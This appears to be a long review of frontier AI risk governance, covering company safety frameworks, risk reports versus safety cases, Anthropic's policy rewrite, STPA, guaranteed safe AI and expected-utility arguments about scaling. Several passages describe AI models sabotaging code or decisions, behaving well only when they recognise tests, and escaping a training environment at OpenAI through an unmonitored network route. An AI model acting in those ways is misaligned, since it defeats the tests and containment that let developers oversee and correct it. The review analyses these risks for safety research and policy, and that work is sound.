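Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

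| Part of the framework | Median score | Best of the twelve on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Meta scored 41% on risk modelling and xAI scored 31%. They were the only companies to publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend begins with stating a risk threshold, so on this evidence none of the companies had properly completed the first step in public.

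The scores measure what companies have written down. A careful company with a vague document scores badly, and a company can get credit for having thresholds even if they are too high to catch anything. For example, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also assessed what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a framework by Campos and others, and Campos also co-authored their assessment. That framework treats harm modelling as part of good practice, so a low score can't show that a company is wrong to do without it.

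Conditional commitments are meant to bind a developer before the test results are known, but some of the findings suggest that they can fail to do so. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. The month before, the company had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Whatever xAI's reason for the change, a threshold does little to constrain a company that can remove it unilaterally.

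### Risk reports in place of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wants companies to publish risk reports, which are less conclusive than safety cases. In Redwood's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he describes a risk report as a collection of the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company. It can contain evidence of danger as well as safety, and the company doesn't have to reach a reassuring conclusion.

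Like Leveson, Greenblatt worries that people who have to argue that a system is safe will be less likely to look for evidence of risk. He also doubts that AI companies could make strong safety cases if very capable systems arrive within a few years, and he doesn't expect companies that can't make them to slow down voluntarily. He thinks demanding safety cases would then mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws probably wouldn't get anyone to act, whereas concrete evidence of danger might.

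Joshua Clymer, who was lead author on two of the safety case papers in the previous section, also prefers risk reports for now. Safety cases take more work and set much stricter conditions on development, which makes them harder to get adopted. Clymer would have companies report the risks they observe without trying to convince everyone that their systems are safe. But he still thinks working on safety cases has improved his understanding of how to reduce the risks.

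The argument about bias seems right, but a risk report only partly avoids the problem, because the company's own staff write it and know which verdict would be convenient. The political argument is stronger, but a regulator that required a safety case could refuse permission when the case failed. A risk report that shows a high risk stops nothing unless somebody has decided beforehand what must happen in response. Greenblatt would keep part of the older idea by having developers say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They might also include a safety case in the report for others to criticise.

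### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has moved from conditional commitments towards risk reports. It wrote in its first policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The second version, in October 2024, allowed it to consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February. The company now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

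thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. This is much weaker than a commitment, since any company is free to pause. Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of the company's first risk report, has said in an interview that scaling policies were never mainly a promise to pause regardless of what others were doing. Hubinger's post, by contrast, had presented them as a way to implement a pause. One commenter who looked back on the post in 2025 thought its argument was roughly right for policies that governments enforce but wrong for voluntary ones.

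Thresholds remain part of the policy, but Anthropic has found one of the most important, for AI that speeds up AI research, increasingly hard to apply. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of that threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the threshold had not required one.

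The current threshold is met when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, compared with 2018 to 2024. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its finding on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A document published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and dated one day earlier, stated that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

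Using a forecast to decide that a capability threshold has been crossed is unusual but probably sensible, since a test result would come only after training. But thresholds were attractive mainly because a test would settle the matter. Some outside evidence supported the forecast. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR had found a few days earlier that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. However, that comparison uses a different starting point from the threshold, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, which makes METR's work harder to check.

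Later that month, Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run. According to Mathur, no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down. He also proposes letting regulators block training when they find the risk unacceptable. This would provide the outside enforcement that voluntary thresholds lack, but regulators would need a way to judge which risks are unacceptable.

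### From pathways to a verdict

Anthropic's risk reports began as practice for obligations it expected to face later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report independently and accepted its conclusion, but disagreed on some details. Bowman later gave a talk about the report called *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, so even the people who write risk reports do not sharply distinguish them from safety cases.

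The reports start by describing how harm could occur. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supposes that powerful organisations, such as governments or AI developers, rely heavily on AI models, for instance to write critical code. A model might then use its access to manipulate decisions or plant security flaws, which would make a later catastrophe more likely. This harm model does not specify what the catastrophe would be.

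The August 2026 report, which covers the period up to 15 July, uses a longer argument. Anthropic sorts possible misalignment by whether the company knows about it and whether it affects a model's behaviour everywhere or only in some contexts. It claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely" to exist, and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also treats reversible threats separately from irreversible ones, and considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from use inside the company. After assessing specific pathways, it rates the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

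How reassuring this is depends partly on what probabilities the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 60%, the chance that severe, pervasive misalignment exists and goes unmitigated is 0.8%. With 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%. Both are well above the 0.1% limit on catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues suggested, although not every unmitigated case would necessarily end in catastrophe.

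Four kinds of evidence support the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the first leaves a 20% chance of misalignment, and each of the other three cuts the odds by a factor of three. If the three are independent, the chance falls to 0.9%. If the three overlap so much that they count as one, it falls only to 7.7%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could weaken several kinds of evidence at once, and Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that such behaviour may be more common than it believes.

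According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. This outside agreement makes Anthropic's conclusion more credible, but not the method Anthropic used to reach it.

Publishing reports regularly has brought mistakes to light. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but now values them, because Anthropic revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose. The disclosure of the gap is good evidence for Greenblatt's view that reports should gather bad news. The gap also shows that a verdict can rest on a safeguard that isn't working. Another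 weakness is that the reports come every three to six months, and a company may have to decide about a training run in between. Anthropic has since refined its rules for updates between reports.

### The risk below the threshold

The main objection to capability thresholds, which Campos raised in 2023, is that they don't specify how much risk remains below them. In the invented example, a model that scores 40 needs no safeguards but still adds 0.004 attacks a year. If it adds that many through each of three kinds of attack, the total is 0.012, which exceeds the regulator's limit of 0.01 even though the model hasn't crossed any of the three thresholds.

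Supporters can reply that developers should set thresholds low enough to leave a margin. In the example, splitting the limit equally among the three kinds of attack would allow about 0.0033 for each, which would require a threshold below 40. Risk reports also help because they can cover models that have not crossed any threshold, as Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 did.

This reply is good as long as the threshold can be set well below the level at which harm becomes plausible. The developer then needs only a rough harm model, good enough to show that weaker models can't contribute much to any of the listed pathways. The reply is harder to defend once models have passed the cautious thresholds, because the remaining question is whether the safeguards are strong enough. In the example, whether a model that scores 80 stays within the limit depends on whether the safeguards stop 90% of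 misuse. If they stop only 85%, the model adds 0.012 attacks a year and exceeds the limit, even though the developer has put safeguards in place as promised.

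## The view that safety should rest on constraints and guarantees

A developer that needs its safeguards to stop 90% of misuse has a problem if they stop only 85%, and it may be unable to tell the difference in advance. Some people would rather not depend on such figures, so they want developers to keep an AI system within fixed limits and, ideally, to prove that it can't leave them. Safety engineers, regulators and computer scientists have each developed a version of this idea.

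### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson argues that many accidents don't start with a broken part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The legs also set off the sensors when they unfolded in flight. This was normal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Every part had met its requirements, so an analyst who checked how each part might break would have missed the problem.

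Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a computer, acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller must enforce constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, often because the controller's model of the process is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the loss of the lander to such an error. The legs vibrated and the computer received a touchdown signal while the spacecraft was still in the air. The computer's model then wrongly placed the spacecraft on the ground, so it disabled the thrusters.

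Leveson and Thomas also object to failure probabilities, which rest on the assumption that parts fail at random in a stable pattern. Software and people don't fail that way. A program with a design flaw goes wrong every time the conditions that trigger the flaw arise. In one of their examples, a manufacturer calculated that an aircraft battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. A fleet of 50 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 50 years to fly that long, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A defender of probabilities can reply that a number may express how strongly someone believes that a flaw exists, even if the flaw isn't random, but this interpretation doesn't make the number accurate.

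### STPA in order

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that Leveson and Thomas built on this theory. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its steps, which an invented training run can illustrate:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Losses: what people want to avoid | The model damages computers outside the company |
| Hazards: conditions that could lead to a loss | The model can reach the internet during training |
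| Control structure: who controls what, and with what feedback | An engineer can pause the run, and a monitor reports network traffic to the engineer |
| Unsafe control actions | The engineer doesn't pause the run while the model has a connection |
| Causal scenarios: how the unsafe action could come about | Someone changes a network setting and opens a route that the monitor doesn't check, so the engineer sees no traffic and believes the environment is closed |

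For each control action, the analyst asks whether taking it, not taking it, or taking it at the wrong time could be dangerous. The analyst then derives requirements from the scenarios. Here, one might be that the run pauses automatically unless a separate test has recently confirmed that nothing can get out. In this example, the monitor and the engineer both do their jobs and the containment still fails, much as it did at OpenAI on 20 September 2026.

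Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. They developed the method, so their account deserves some caution. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps carry over to AI but need adapting, because some models are opaque and produce complex outputs. None of the three systems was likely to work against its own controllers, a possibility that frontier developers have to consider.

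STPA still uses causal models. The *STPA Primer* gives it the same goal as any other hazard analysis: to identify the scenarios that lead to losses. The last step of STPA produces a harm model without probabilities, and Touzet and colleagues list STPA with fault trees and event trees as a way to build scenarios. Leveson rejects the assumption that harm always comes from a chain of failures that can be quantified.

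For a scaling decision, the developer therefore gets a list of conditions to meet before the run continues. It doesn't learn how much risk remains after meeting them, or which of two gaps to close first. The analysis also covers only what the developer's side has some control over, which leaves out what other people do with published weights.

### What five industries demand and what they estimate

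Regulators in older industries set some requirements that don't depend on probabilities. They take a severe accident as given, make pessimistic assumptions about everything else, and ask whether the system stays within fixed limits. The system passes or fails. Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries combine such requirements with estimates of risk:

| Industry | Demanded outright | Estimated |
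|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor stays within set limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature, after a major coolant pipe breaks | How often the core would suffer damage, how often radiation would escape, and what it would do to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | The likelihood and severity of other hazards, in broad categories |
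| Cybersecurity | Little, though engineers score software flaws by severity, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Expected losses in money |
| Finance | Banks withstand a prescribed crisis, such as a severe recession | The loss a portfolio will probably not exceed, and the average loss when it does |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Only new hazards that have no track record |

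The Navy's submarine safety programme comes closest to the view in this section. It doesn't accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues conclude that all five industries mix the two approaches, and that AI should do the same. Cybersecurity fits this conclusion least well, because a severity score isn't a requirement.

The history of other industries is some evidence against relying on fixed requirements alone. In the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with the fixed tests, and probabilistic methods became much more influential afterwards. Aviation regulators made a similar change from the late 1990s, when they recognised that complying with design standards didn't prevent accidents caused by interactions between people, procedures and technology.

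Passing a fixed test doesn't make an accident impossible, either. A reactor that survives every prescribed accident still has some chance of core damage from an accident nobody prescribed. Touzet and colleagues therefore ask for more than the requirements in their survey achieve when they call for the probability of the worst AI harms to be zero.

Fixed requirements also depend on causal knowledge. Nuclear engineers use their knowledge of how reactors fail to choose which accidents to prescribe, and they use physics to work out how the plant would respond. Touzet and colleagues think AI developers can't yet do either. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a stable list of credible accidents, and models sometimes find ways around their rules. Nobody can directly test a catastrophe such as loss of control, or say with confidence which measurements would warn of one.

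### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal tries to supply the theory that AI safety lacks. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence that a system is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's underlying technology for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of ChatGPT's release. The paper compares AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

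Their proposal has three parts. One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them:

- The world model is a mathematical description of what the AI's outputs would do in the world. Here it describes how molecular structures cause disease.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. For instance, the risk that someone could use a sequence to make a pathogen must stay below a set bound.
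- The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $m$ the world model. The specification assigns them a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the AI stays within the rules. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

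The AI's outputs reach the world only after the verifier has approved them, so the AI itself can remain a black box. A developer with a sound verifier could make scaling decisions without forecasting what its next model will be able to do, because the verifier would block a dangerous output from any model. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that once the specifications and methods exist, checking each new system would take fairly little effort. But anyone who stole the model's weights would run them without the verifier, so the developer would still have to consider that pathway to harm separately.

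### A causal definition of harm

If the specification forbids harm, somebody has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition that starts from a causal model, like the graph of skill, test score and attack in the first section but with equations in place of probability tables. They add a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. Suppose event $x$ leads to outcome $o$, and an alternative $x'$ would have led to $o'$ instead. Then $x$ causes harm if, for some such alternative,

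$$u(o) < u_{\text{default}} \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < u(o')$$

For example, a medical AI recommends drug A, which gives the patient a utility of 0.6, when drug B would have given 0.9. If the default is 0.5, the AI did no harm, although it could have given better advice. If the default is 0.8, it did harm. If no other choice had given more than 0.6, the AI would have done no harm, whatever the default.

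Whether an action counts as harmful therefore depends largely on the choice of default, which no measurement can settle. Comparing an action with its alternatives is also a problem, because a company could argue that if it hadn't released a dangerous model, a competitor would have released one just as bad, so its own release did no harm. A usable definition would have to deal with such cases, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the full definition of causation is more complicated than this version. They call their definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

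### Bounding the probability of harm

A single world model may be wrong, and many machine learning systems are confidently wrong in new situations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a co-author of the proposal, wants an AI system to consider many theories of the world and weight each by its probability given the data. He and colleagues have worked on using these weights to bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm, by looking for theories that are still plausible but predict a bad result.

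Suppose three invented theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 20% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probabilities, is about 0.2%. A system that allows anything below 1% would go ahead. A cautious system would instead take the worst prediction among all theories with a probability of at least 1%, which is 20%, and block the action. If $w(T)$ is the probability of theory $T$, $h(T)$ the chance of harm it predicts, and $c$ the cut-off, then the true theory $T^*$ satisfies

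$$h(T^*) \le \max_{T:\; w(T) \ge c} h(T) \qquad \text{provided that } w(T^*) \ge c$$

The final condition is the difficult part. With a cut-off of 5%, the system would ignore theory C and allow the action, which would be a serious mistake if C were true. With a very low cut-off, it would block almost everything, since some far-fetched theory predicts disaster from nearly any action. More data will usually raise the weight of the true theory, but only if that theory is among those the system considers. Computing the weights exactly is also usually infeasible, so a real system would have to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues think recent methods may make good approximations possible, with accuracy improving as the system uses more computing power.

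### Whether a guarantee can replace a causal model

The verifier's result is about the AI in the world model $m$, and it carries over to the real world only as far as $m$ is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If a proof covers $n$ steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then the AI will keep to the specification in reality with probability at least

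$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps. To promise 99.9% over 10,000 steps, the developer would need a world model that is wrong at most about once in 10 million steps. An error in the model, like a false claim in a safety case, need not lead to harm, but the proof can't show how often it would.

The world model also has to predict what would happen if the AI did one thing instead of another, which makes it a causal model. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, a stricter demand than the forum commenter made in 2023. The proposal is an alternative to testing and rough estimates, but it still relies on a causal model of harm.

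Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans against people would need accurate predictions about the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be too. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

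The last reply seems right, but it supports harm models equally well. The reply about dangerous AI is weaker. An AI might predict the world well even if no one can turn its knowledge into a model that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. The guarantee also has to hold for every plan a hostile AI might try, while the AI needs only one that works. A model can include only the kinds of uncertainty that its builders thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup when they appear, which helps if the first sign comes before the harm.

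A guarantee doesn't require the world model to forecast what people will do, as long as the verifier checks the specification against everything they might do. A machine that can't make a certain pathogen is safe in that respect whether two people or two thousand want the pathogen, so nobody has to estimate the number of attackers, which caused a lot of trouble in the uplift models. But this works only for narrow specifications. If the system is a chatbot and the world model assumes people might do anything with its advice, some of them could do harm with almost any answer, and the verifier would have to reject nearly everything.

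### What developers could guarantee so far

Harm is vague, with disputed borderline cases, so people usually specify something measurable that tends to go with it. A capable AI may then find actions that satisfy the measure and still do harm. Verification is also difficult, even for fairly simple programs, and takes highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems with a narrow knowledge of mathematics and programming could do much of this work.

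Progress since then has not reached frontier models. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI without goals of its own that could estimate whether another system's actions are dangerous. At the end of that year, Touzet and colleagues still considered AI safety impossible to verify with the certainty of traditional engineering. They called for much more research on provably safe systems, a goal they supported but thought was far away. A developer deciding on a training run now would have to stop in order to wait for a complete guarantee, and whether it should do so depends on how much precaution it ought to take.

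Partial guarantees look more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. For scaling decisions, the most useful partial guarantee might be a verified training environment. "No data leaves this network" is much easier to specify than "the model does no harm", and checking that property might have revealed the faulty setting at OpenAI before the model found it. The proof would still depend on a correct model of the equipment. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover.

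## Whether a scaling decision should maximise expected utility

Without a complete guarantee, a developer has to choose between scaling at some risk and waiting. The standard theory of such choices says to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Let $B$ be what society gains if the developer scales now instead of waiting, $p$ the chance of catastrophe that scaling adds, and $L$ the loss if the catastrophe happens. The developer should scale if

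$$B > pL, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{B}{L}$$

If the gain $B$ is \$500 billion and the loss $L$ is \$100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the break-even chance $B/L$ is 0.5%.

Now suppose that estimates of $p$ run from 0.01% to 5%. At the low end, the expected loss is \$10 billion, so scaling has an expected net gain of \$490 billion. At the high end, the expected loss is \$5 trillion, so scaling has an expected net loss of \$4.5 trillion. People who accept the rule and agree on $B$ and $L$ can therefore still reach opposite decisions because their estimates of $p$ differ. The estimate only has to be precise enough to place $p$ above or below $B/L$, which is 0.5% here. Two people who put $p$ at 1% and 5% should both wait under the rule.

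### Calculations without a causal model

The forum commenter of 2023 thought it very difficult to apply expected utility without a model of the disaster. People do it anyway. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom, a philosopher, supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

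$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 97\%$$

This calculation gives a break-even chance of death from AI, but it doesn't estimate the actual chance or model how AI would kill anyone. At a risk of exactly 97%, life expectancy would be 42 years, because people would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying immediately. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom goes on to consider models in which extra years count for less. The break-even chance also depends heavily on the assumed benefit. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

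The forum post *Guys I might be an e/acc* uses guessed numbers to weigh a ten-year pause on AI. (An e/acc, or effective accelerationist, wants AI to advance faster.) The author assumes that the pause would halve the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, and that AI would otherwise end death. At 60 million deaths a year, 600 million people would die because of the pause. Cutting the risk to eight billion people by five percentage points would save only 400 million lives in expectation, so the author weakly opposes a pause. But the pause would break even if it cut the risk by 7.5 points. If it reduced the risk from 10% to 2%, it would save a net 40 million lives in expectation.

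The author admits that small changes to the guesses could reverse the answer. The most important guess is how much safer ten years of research would make AI. Anyone defending a figure for that would have to explain which routes to extinction the research would close.

### What waiting is worth

In its simple form, the rule of maximising expected utility treats waiting as doing nothing, although a developer can usually learn something while waiting and scale later if what it learns is favourable.

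Suppose a developer is 95% sure that $p$ is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 5%. The average is about 0.26%, which is below the break-even chance, so under the rule the developer should scale, with an expected net gain of about \$240 billion. Now suppose a year's delay would cost \$50 billion and reveal which value is right. The developer could then scale only if $p$ turned out to be low, and its expected net gain would be about \$415 billion, so waiting is better than scaling now.

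Real tests reveal less, but if they never raise a false alarm, waiting is still worth the \$50 billion in this example as long as they catch the danger more than 22% of the time. This holds only if the developer would act on a bad result, because a company that will scale whatever the tests show gains nothing from waiting for them.

Bostrom also models the timing of a launch when safety research gradually reduces the risk while people keep dying. An early launch is best when research is either very fast or very slow, because fast research soon makes the system safe and slow research makes waiting nearly pointless. Delays are longest when research speed is in between, and in most of the cases they last less than ten years. When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch if the tests go well and continue working if they don't, rather than to set a date in advance. The tests in this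 model can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so tests like these would be little use to a developer that needs to know whether the risk is below 0.5%.

The timing of the pause also matters. Bostrom would often move quickly until the system exists and then pause before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest from the system itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that an early pause protects more of the remaining development, so a later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. Both conditions are plausible for AI. But a late pause doesn't help if the model causes harm during training, and the escapes at OpenAI in 2026 make that possibility harder to dismiss.

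### Who gains and who loses

So far $B$ and $L$ have been society's gain and loss, but companies decide whether to scale. Suppose the company keeps \$50 billion of the \$500 billion gain, and can lose at most its own value of \$1 trillion in a catastrophe. It breaks even at a 5% chance of catastrophe, ten times society's break-even chance. If $p$ is 2%, scaling on average earns the company \$30 billion and costs society \$1.5 trillion. A company can therefore estimate the risk honestly and follow the rule correctly, but still make a decision that is terrible for everyone else.

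*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar conclusion about timing. It finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even larger ones. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country does best by pausing once the risk exceeds a threshold that depends on how far it leads or lags in the race, so two rivals could both pause out of self-interest. The 15% risk in that analysis comes from surveys of experts, so its main input also has no causal model behind it.

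Bostrom also points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours launching sooner. His calculations count only people who already exist, and counting future people can reverse the result. A commenter on the forum post noted that if a trillion people would live after the arrival of advanced AI, a pause that cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save a billion of them in expectation, which is more than the 600 million lives that would be lost because of the pause.

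### What extinction costs

\$100 trillion is far too low a figure for the loss from human extinction. American estimates of the value of a life are around \$10 million. At that value, eight billion lives come to \$80,000 trillion, not counting future generations, and the break-even chance of extinction for a \$500 billion gain falls from 0.5% to about 6 in a million.

The gain could also be far larger than \$500 billion. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a yearly chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile if

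$$10\% > 6\delta$$

If the yearly risk is 1%, the cost is 6% and people should carry on, but if the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more, so at some point they should stop using AI even in the 1% case. When they should stop depends on a parameter $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With $\gamma = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. People should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With $\gamma = 2$, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

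In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| $\gamma$ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If $\gamma$ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a little more risk than 10% growth does, because utility is bounded above. Longer lives justify much more risk, since they directly offset the risk of death. As people give the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but it can exceed 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all future generations would live longer too.

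One commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that the results mostly restate the assumptions, since anyone with such a utility function cares little about enormously good or terrible futures. The objection is largely fair. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that many people would disagree. The models are still useful because they show what someone has to believe to accept a given risk.

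### Whether going slower is safer

The rule assumes that scaling adds risk compared with waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk. They distinguish the risk of being at a certain level of technology from the risk of moving to the next one. If a dangerous stage has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe per year, spending ten years in it adds about 2%, while getting through it in five adds about 1%. If the danger comes from taking the step itself, speed makes no difference. Three training runs with a 1% risk each add up to about 3% whether they take two years or ten, and a developer can lower the total only by making the runs safer or doing fewer of them.

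They also argue that richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and later fall, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

This is a good reason not to assume that stagnation is safe. It supports scaling AI in particular less strongly, because the argument concerns technology advancing as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speeding up dangerous technologies without the protective ones can raise the risk, and a frontier training run may do that.

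*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes both kinds of risk and adds an option that the simple rule leaves out. A company could keep developing AI at the same speed but move computing power from its customers to safety research. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these numbers as consequences of judgements about risk, not as estimates. But they show that a developer can get the wrong answer by comparing only two options, even if its estimate of $p$ is right.

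### When safety measures make things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, use expected utility to argue against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so when she falls she is more badly hurt. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen.
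2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Suppose AI would fail soon and kill 10,000 people, but a safety measure would delay the failure until AI could kill 10 million. The measure increases expected deaths unless it has at least a 99.9% chance of preventing the failure altogether.

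Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. A second group would limit the damage of a failure, and a third would count the benefits and lessons that come before and after it. Cappelen and colleagues think all three replies face serious challenges, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and could fall behind the danger just long enough for a disaster.

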